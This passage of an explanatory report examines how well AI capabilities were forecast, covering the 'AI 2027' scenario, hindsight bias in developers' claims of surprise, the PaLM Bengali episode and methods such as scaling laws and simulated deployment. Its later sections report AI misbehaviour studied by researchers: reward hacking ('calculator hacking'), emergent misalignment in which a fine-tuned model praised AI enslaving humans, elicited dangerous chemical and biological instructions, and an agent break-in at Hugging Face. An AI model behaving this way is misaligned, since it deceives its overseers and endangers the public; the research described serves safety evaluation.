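The 65 per cent is an average of very different results. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The authors got 65 per cent by averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but almost half of those concern computing power, which the authors thought deserved less weight. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions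 of events to be on pace, though such descriptions are easier to satisfy than numbers. The 65 per cent figure is more credible because it counts against their own scenario.

Since then, they have repeatedly changed their forecast dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had continued a fast trend. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at November 2027 and estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median was January 2030.

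On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four of its researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7 times, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027 unless the companies deliberately slow down.

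Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Citing data on internal use at OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the scenario or extrapolations of METR's benchmark imply. Between June and October, he writes, the 80 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's systems on real tasks grew far more slowly than either predicted. Naam and METR measured different things at different companies, so both could be right. If so, research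 at one company in 2026 went faster than "AI 2027" predicted, while AI at another could handle only shorter tasks than it predicted.

### Developers, experts and professional forecasters

The contests give little basis for comparing developers with everyone else. The clearest comparison is between experts and superforecasters on four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The experts' forecasts were closer to the results on all four, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects.

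In 2023 Steinhardt ranked five sources of forecasts on only two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He put Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by how well their forecasts for 2024 agreed with newer ones on Metaculus. He had earlier thought, from casual conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. He thought the tournament's experts did better partly because they put more effort into formal predictions.

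None of these contests reports developers' answers separately. The institute's panel mixes industry leaders with academics and policy researchers, and 73 per cent of the AI Digest participants said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. For the Olympiad, the nearest thing to a developer's forecast is the OpenAI researcher's willingness to bet against gold at two to one. He had nearly three more years of evidence than the tournament's participants.

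In one prominent written forecast, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6 per cent, using a more exact definition because Anthropic's was too loose to test. Anthropic was far more optimistic than this well-informed outsider, but the date has not yet passed.

### How often do other technologies jump?

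A forecaster who extends a trend will fail badly if the trend breaks. AI Impacts, the research group that studied progress in chess and Go, searched for such breaks in 37 technological trends. As in its chess study, it measured each break in years of ordinary progress. It extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, whichever seemed to fit (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

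Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of a break from trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. At the earlier rate of two doublings per thousand years, that jump of eleven doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years.

Grace counted ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, none of them in computing, and another five that each brought between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too unclear to show that anything remarkable had happened. These counts don't show what share of technologies jump, because the researchers looked for jumps and one trend can contain several.

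The choice of curve can also change how far ahead of a trend something appears. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens towards a limit, which fits the earlier ships better. Some jumps were predictable in principle. A ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw the range of rockets growing could have forecast a jump in the record speed for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic.

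In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considers jumps of more than ten years' progress rare for measures that people care about. It excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero, which would rule out some of the sudden gains on language-model tests. It had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in playing several games with one system, but had not investigated it.

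AlphaGo and AlphaZero were modest surprises by this standard, because each was at most about two years ahead of a long trend. Minerva's gain of more than 40 points on MATH looks like a much larger surprise, but the benchmark was about a year old, so there was almost no earlier trend to compare it with.

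## How far can developers be believed when they say a capability surprised them?

A developer's claim of surprise is most believable when a record from before the result supports it, or when the claim goes against the developer's interests. Companies can gain from appearing surprised, which is a greater worry than hindsight bias, because hindsight bias makes people forget that they were surprised. OpenAI's staff were surprised by ChatGPT, but mainly by how many people wanted it. A claim that a Google model had taught itself Bengali turned out to be mostly wrong when people looked at its training data.

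### What knowing the outcome does to memory

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the passage with an added last sentence saying which outcome had occurred. For three of those groups, the sentence was false.

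Students who had not read an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the passages. In every one, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds.

He then asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction hardly helped. Another 94 students had to guess how other people, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome rated it 8.7 points more likely than those who had not. A separate study comes closest to a developer's recollection. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the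 chances of various events. Up to six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

Later evidence on hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. A newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found a bias of about the original size, but also that people could correct it. Participants who knew the outcome put its likelihood at 58.85 per cent at first, and at 49.22 per cent when the researchers asked them to judge it as if they did not know what had happened. An interviewer may therefore get a better answer by asking developers what they would have said beforehand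 than by asking whether the result was likely.

*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes three forms of the bias: misremembering one's own forecast, feeling that the event was bound to happen, and feeling that one could have foreseen it. These can occur separately, so a developer may recall a forecast correctly and still describe the result as inevitable.

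A correction might lower the even odds that David Silver recalled for AlphaGo Zero. If his memory shifted by 10.8 points, the students' average, he would have said about 39 per cent before the result. If the odds doubled in his memory, he would have said 33 per cent. These figures indicate only the direction and rough size of the error, because students judging an obscure war are a poor model for a researcher recalling his own project.

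### What companies gain from surprise and from foresight

Claims of surprise attract publicity, because an ability that startled its makers is a better story than one they had planned. DeepMind's phrase about arriving a decade early and DeepSeek's "aha moment" both spread widely for this reason. Google's executives discussed unexpected abilities on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, when the company was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) describes a normally press-shy company that was "very worried" and had begun a PR offensive.

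Surprise also supports arguments for caution. In the same programme, Pichai said Google was holding back more advanced versions of its chatbot Bard, partly to give society time to get used to the technology. That policy is easier to defend if nobody can predict what the next model will do. The argument may be right, but a company that makes it has a reason to emphasise the surprises and say less about the abilities it expected.

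A company may also want to distance itself from what its system does. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious "emergent" properties makes regulation harder, and that companies must not shift accountability onto AI systems. Her point is relevant to Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. That may well be true, but it also makes the company look less responsible for a dangerous ability.

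When recruiting or raising money, developers benefit instead from appearing to have foresight. Investors are more likely to pay for a large training run if the developers seem to know what it will produce, and researchers prefer to join a laboratory that seems to have been right before. Fischhoff noted that people find it flattering to believe, or to lead others to believe, that they knew all along. The same company can therefore want to appear far-sighted to investors and surprised on television, so the audience for a statement matters.

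### ChatGPT and its users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times story summarised by Business Insider. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic's account, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users within five days, ten times the highest guess.

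Brockman's guess and the betting pool both came before the result, but journalists learned of them afterwards from people at OpenAI, and nobody seems to have published the original messages. Still, people are less likely to misremember a bet than a feeling. Both forecasts were about popularity, not about what the model could do.

The best public record is Sam Altman's launch-day announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible", warned that it still had many limitations, and wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think". He was cautious about the product but confident about language interfaces, and he wrote before he could have known how the public would respond.

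OpenAI's staff had several reasons for caution about releasing ChatGPT. According to The Verge's interviews, reproduced by Techyes (2024), the team saw the model's obvious limitations and discussed turning it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for keeping it general. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. The team was also nervous because Meta's chatbot Galactica had just gone offline after generating false research. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, recalled that executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT at all. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* quotes him as saying that people were not sure it was "worth our time".

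Much of what ChatGPT could do was already available. Schulman told Patel (2024), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that OpenAI had models that followed instructions before ChatGPT. Business Insider reports that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, at first had no graphical interface, which would have made it hard for most people to use. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review, in an article with the same title, that the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, in Khaleej Times, reports that rivals at larger companies made the same point with some annoyance. The rivals had an obvious motive to play ChatGPT down, but the people who built it agreed with them on this point.

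OpenAI seems to have misjudged what ChatGPT could do as well as how the public would respond. Brockman told Forbes in February 2023 that none of the staff had thought "This is really useful", and whether a system is useful depends partly on what it can do. Millions of users tried it on tasks that the team had not tested, or had tested and found disappointing. The developers seem to have given too much weight to the failures they knew about and too little to how often an imperfect answer is good enough.

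The story of an accidental success also suits OpenAI, because a company blamed for starting a race has reason to say that it never meant to. But the accounts agree on details that would be hard to invent together, such as the bets, the debate over waiting for GPT-4 and the phrase "low-key research preview", which employees later printed on laptop stickers. Another Business Insider article reports that Brockman wrote a year after ChatGPT's launch that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on that account the team had expected a great success but was wrong about which model would bring it.

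### Chess games in the training data

The people surprised by GPT-3.5's chess ability were outside OpenAI. In September 2023, users found that one version of the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, could play at roughly 1,800 Elo, the level of a good club player, when given the moves so far in the notation that chess databases use. The chat version played far worse and often suggested illegal moves. Many people took the instruct version's play as evidence that a language model had picked up chess simply by reading the internet.

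That December, OpenAI published a paper on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, which used chess puzzles as one of its tests. According to an appendix, GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in the same notation, and OpenAI had kept only games between players rated 1,800 or higher. That deliberate selection is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4's chess ability was an accident.

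However, the appendix is about GPT-4, not the GPT-3.5 model that the users had tested. OpenAI may have filtered the earlier model's games in the same way, or GPT-3.5 may have learned from whatever games were on the web. The model's playing strength was close to the minimum rating for GPT-4's chess data. This suggests similar filtering but doesn't prove it, since a model trained on a mixture of good games need not play at the level of the weakest ones. OpenAI does not seem to have said that the chess result surprised it. Outsiders had assumed the ability was unintended because nobody had advertised it.

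### What the Musk emails add

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, and the case made some of its early emails public. The emails are useful because their writers were not addressing the press. The most relevant are about OpenAI's work on Dota 2.

In mid-2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, privately told Elon Musk that the team would solve the one-against-one version of Dota 2 within a month. OpenAI's program beat a leading professional on stage that August, so the forecast was roughly right. But Musk was a major donor, which gave Sutskever a reason to sound confident.

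In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that its work on five-against-five Dota 2 was going better than expected. She added that the sharp improvement had made some people at OpenAI worry that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had thought. Three months later, OpenAI admitted that it had been wrong about what such games would need. The email supports that admission because it records the surprise before there was any publicity to gain from it. But Zilis was passing on what others had told her, and she did not say what they had expected.

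These emails are mostly about money, control of the company and competition with Google. They contain little about what GPT-2 or GPT-3 would be able to do, partly because Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, before either model existed. So they neither confirm nor contradict the later accounts of these models.

### Checking a claim step by step

Anyone can test a claim of surprise with a few questions. What is the earliest dated version of the claim? Did the training data or the training objective include the skill? Did the claim come from the people who built the system, or from a spokesman or journalist? What result would not have surprised the developers? Did anyone write down an expectation beforehand? The Bengali story is a good test case because Google's researchers published enough to answer most of these questions.

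Most people heard the claim about the language model PaLM and Bengali on *60 Minutes* on 16 April 2023, but it began at Google's developer conference in May 2022. There, Pichai (2022) showed PaLM answering questions in Bengali after two examples. It correctly named the national song of Bangladesh, which he called "not that surprising", because the answer would exist in Bengali text. He was more impressed that it could list popular pizza toppings in New York, since PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". He was claiming that the model could connect the two languages without having seen translations, not that it had never seen Bengali.

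The CBS version was much stronger. In Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator says that a Google program adapted on its own to Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, then says that after very little prompting in Bengali the model could "translate all of Bengali". He did not say that Google had left Bengali out of the model's training, but the editing made it sound as if he had. Quartz attributed the narrator's claim to him, and Futurism wrote that he had "admitted" it.

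Both versions are false, because the training data included Bengali. Within days, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026 per cent of the data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Even if a Bengali word takes several tokens, that is as much text as several hundred books.

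In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (May 2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched PaLM's training data for translations that nobody had deliberately included. They used software to find passages that mixed English with another language, then match sentences with the same meaning. They found more than 30 million translated pairs in 44 languages, including 43,046 in Bengali and English. Such software makes mistakes, especially in less common languages, but even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were wrong, more than 4,000 would remain, so "never seen" was incorrect.

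| Speaker | Claim | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, May 2022 | PaLM had never seen parallel Bengali and English sentences | about 43,000 pairs |
| CBS narrator, April 2023 | the program was not trained to know Bengali | about 200 million tokens of Bengali |
| James Manyika, April 2023 | it could translate all of Bengali | far lower scores than for French |

Manyika's claim is harder to test because, as Bender objected, it is unclear what "all of Bengali" means. Briakou and colleagues scored PaLM's translations from English from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. With five examples in the prompt, the model scored 47.2 for Bengali and 70.7 for French. Scores in different scripts are not strictly comparable, but these results don't suggest complete mastery of Bengali.

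Google spokesman Jason Post defended a narrower claim. He told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, and that it had trained the model only to complete sentences, not to translate or answer questions. That is a fair description of the training objective, but a model can learn to translate by learning to complete sentences, as OpenAI's researchers had argued about GPT-2.

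Briakou and colleagues also tested how much the accidental translations mattered by training small models with and without them. Removing them lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score for translating the most common languages into English, with no examples in its prompt, from 12.5 to 5.1 on the BLEU scale. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to depend less on translated text, so PaLM might have translated some Bengali without it. Part of the ability that impressed Pichai was probably real, although results from a model 67 times smaller than PaLM may not hold for PaLM itself.

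None of the speakers in the table presented himself as one of PaLM's builders. Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, did call the translations of large language models "surprisingly good". But they were surprised by the quality, and they looked for its cause in the training data, arriving at a much less mysterious explanation than the one given on television.

It is harder to say what Google expected. In the speech that introduced the Bengali example, Pichai also announced 24 new languages for Google Translate, using a method that learns to translate a language without seeing any direct translations. Google was about to offer this ability in a product, so it can hardly have thought it impossible for PaLM. It should have expected some translation from PaLM, with only the quality in doubt.

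No one seems to have published a forecast of PaLM's Bengali score before Google tested the model. The closest earlier prediction is the hypothesis that OpenAI published with GPT-2, three years before Pichai's speech. It predicted the kind of ability he showed, but not how well PaLM would do.

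## Which methods would have given earlier warning?

Developers had a fair chance of foreseeing a jump in an ability when they already tested for it and smaller models showed a trace of it. GPT-3's arithmetic met both conditions, and OpenAI later forecast part of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Forecasting methods help much less with abilities that come from a new way of training, or that nobody has thought to test.

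### Forecasts for GPT-4

GPT-4 was too expensive to train by trial and error, so OpenAI built training software that behaved predictably at every size and used small runs to forecast the large one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the small models used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. To forecast the loss, the team fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training computation, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and the final loss fell close to the curve.

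The team also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, the programming test that OpenAI had written for Codex. It gave each model many attempts at each problem and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. Across a group of problems, it found that

−(average log of the pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. This formula can turn tiny scores into a forecast. Suppose someone had applied it to GPT-3's three-digit addition, taking 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters and 8 per cent at 13 billion. The left side falls from 4.6 to 2.5, which makes k about 0.78. At 175 billion parameters it would be about 0.33, which corresponds to a score of 72 per cent. GPT-3 scored 80. But two points are a thin basis for a forecast. If the 13-billion model had scored 6 per cent instead of 8, the forecast would have been 58.

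OpenAI recorded its forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, using only information from before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published the forecasts only with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also made forecasts that failed.

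The same report describes a reversed trend on Hindsight Neglect, which comes from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Models must judge whether someone was right to take a bet whose outcome is already known. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs. It does not seem to have published any for o3 or GPT-6 Astra.

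### Where small models mislead

Scores on many tasks follow less regular trends than scores on HumanEval. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores depend on loss. Only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Trends also depended on the details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, perhaps because the two groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

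Very small models can also give a poor forecast of the loss itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. Accuracy depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how large each adjustment to the parameters should be. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 64, they found one that extrapolated poorly, and with 256, they found an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. Even after good tuning, small errors grow as the curve is extended, so the researchers recommend small runs mainly for learning how a design behaves.

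Chance also affects when a model learns an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten models at each size, each started from different random parameters. Larger models learned a simple repetition task earlier on average, but the timing varied randomly, and some small models never learned it. A single small model that lacks an ability is therefore weak evidence that larger models will lack it.

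### Light extra training as a probe

When every available model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked around this with partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned each version on different amounts of data from a task. After fine-tuning, the ability appeared in weaker versions of the model, and more data moved it to weaker versions still. They described the shift as

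E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples, E is the pre-training loss at which a model begins to beat chance, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

The researchers checked their forecasts against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks. The forecasts for all four were within 0.1 of the correct loss, but they gave little advance warning, because a small difference in loss can represent a large difference in computation. The method could forecast results on MMLU and GSM8K for models trained with up to about four times as much computation, but only about twice as much on the other two benchmarks.

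This method would probably have shown OpenAI, from versions of GPT-3 that could not yet add three-digit numbers, that the full model would be well past the point where the ability begins, though it would not have predicted the full model's score. It might also have revealed the value of chain-of-thought prompting, since scratchpads helped fine-tuned models with only 40 million parameters, but someone would first have had to think of asking a model for its intermediate steps.

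Snell and colleagues also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems. The researchers could not check their forecast because that would take a larger model trained on the same data.

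Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for warning signs inside the network instead. He trained 30 small language models of the same design and recorded when each formed a component that attends to the preceding token. The timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns, typically about 15 per cent of a training run in advance. In an artificial language designed to defeat the method, this sign alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a stricter rule gave none. Howe recorded his predictions before collecting the data, but he tested only small models. Like the measures for grokking, the method also requires researchers to already know an ability's precursor.

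### Behaviours too rare to see in testing

A model may do something too rarely to appear in a test of a thousand requests, but often enough that millions of users will soon see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each request would produce a given behaviour, even when it had not yet done so, and examined how the highest p grew with the number of requests. Each time the number of requests increases tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest request falls by a roughly constant factor.

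For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 4.1 at 100,000 requests, so the riskiest of those should have a chance of about 1.7 per cent.

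The researchers tested this on requests to Anthropic's Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts for the riskiest request were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. It could not have predicted the break-in at Hugging Face from ordinary requests, because many agents carried out that break-in together, using software tools.

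OpenAI has since tried to make the tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used those rates as forecasts for real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at data from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

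When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward during training without doing the task as intended. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

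OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced in June that the company had begun using simulated deployment in its safety reviews. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method remains weak on very rare events. A behaviour with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in any one reply has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in 500 replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such probabilities from 500 samples. Researchers alter the model to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for how much more likely each reply has become.

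### The length of task a model can complete

Outsiders cannot train a laboratory's smaller models, but they can plot the results of each new release. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR found that this horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by AISI and Anthropic were about 4 months.

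Over two years, a 7-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and an 89-day one by about 290. A forecaster who extended the slower trend from the beginning of 2024 could therefore have underestimated the horizon two years later by a factor of more than 25. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent, but a change of that size would lengthen the 89-day doubling time only slightly.

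METR has also begun to run out of long tasks, so its measure became least informative when models were improving fastest. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

Trend lines have had mixed success. The 2011 trend line for Go was off by only a year. AISI's trend line for hacking showed rapid progress, but not how far Mythos Preview would exceed it. Extrapolating ARC-AGI scores up to early 2024 would not have predicted o3's result, because scores rose only after OpenAI changed how it trained its models.

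### Asking people before they see the result

In February 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give dangerous advice and praise the idea of AI enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to the team's summary, reproduced in Boing Boing (2025).

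*On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that when people on Twitter called the finding obvious, Evans could point to the survey. The survey works well because respondents cannot tell which results are real and answer before hindsight bias can affect them. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* treats their surprise as evidence of an alarming gap in understanding.

The survey recorded surprise but gave no warning, because Evans and his colleagues already had their results. The same method could give developers a warning if they asked staff for their expected scores before a training run and sealed the answers until it ended. At OpenAI, this might have recorded how much the staff disagreed about the Mathematical Olympiad. An anonymous form would have avoided the worry about morale that stopped one researcher from betting.

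Tests on smaller models might have missed emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models and was worse in larger ones. The original experiments found a strong effect in a 32-billion-parameter model, so a warning was possible, but a developer could easily have tested a model that didn't show it.

### Margins and repeated tests

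Companies' safety frameworks have to work even when forecasts are wrong. Companies can act before a model clearly reaches a danger level, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, or repeat their tests as models improve. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

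The margin has to cover the growth between tests, which over six months is a factor of 2^(6/T), where T is the doubling time in months. Suppose a company considers a 10-hour time horizon dangerous and finds that its current model has a horizon of 3 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Horizon at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8.5 hours |
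| 89 days | about 4.1 times | 12.4 hours |

A six-month interval is safe at the two slower rates, but at the fastest one the company would pass its limit before testing again. It could test every three months instead, so the horizon would only about double between tests.

Even this margin assumes that progress stays on trend and that the test shows everything the model can do. Progress in Mythos Preview's hacking did not stay on trend, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 missed some of what it could do. A company therefore needs a larger margin than the table suggests, and should test each important new model regardless of the date. Testing once per fourfold increase in computation may also be too infrequent, since Snell and colleagues' method gave that much warning on only two of their four benchmarks.

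### Abilities that nobody thought to test

A margin doesn't help if the company never runs the relevant test, a danger that Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Most of the forecasting methods also depend on knowing what to test for. OpenAI needed HumanEval before it could forecast a coding score, and Snell and colleagues needed training examples for each task. Evans's team could include the strangest results in its survey only because it had already seen them.

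Simulating deployment is a partial exception, because reviewers can read the new model's replies and notice misbehaviour they had not anticipated. Williams and colleagues concluded after GPT-5.1's release that such a review would have revealed its calculator hacking beforehand. People also tend to ask a model for things they think it can do, so old conversations may contain few requests that would reveal a new ability.

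A developer can give a varied group of outsiders access before release and let them experiment. This doesn't produce a forecast, and nobody can say when the testers have looked hard enough. But it can find abilities nobody thought to test for, as AI Dungeon's players did with step-by-step reasoning.
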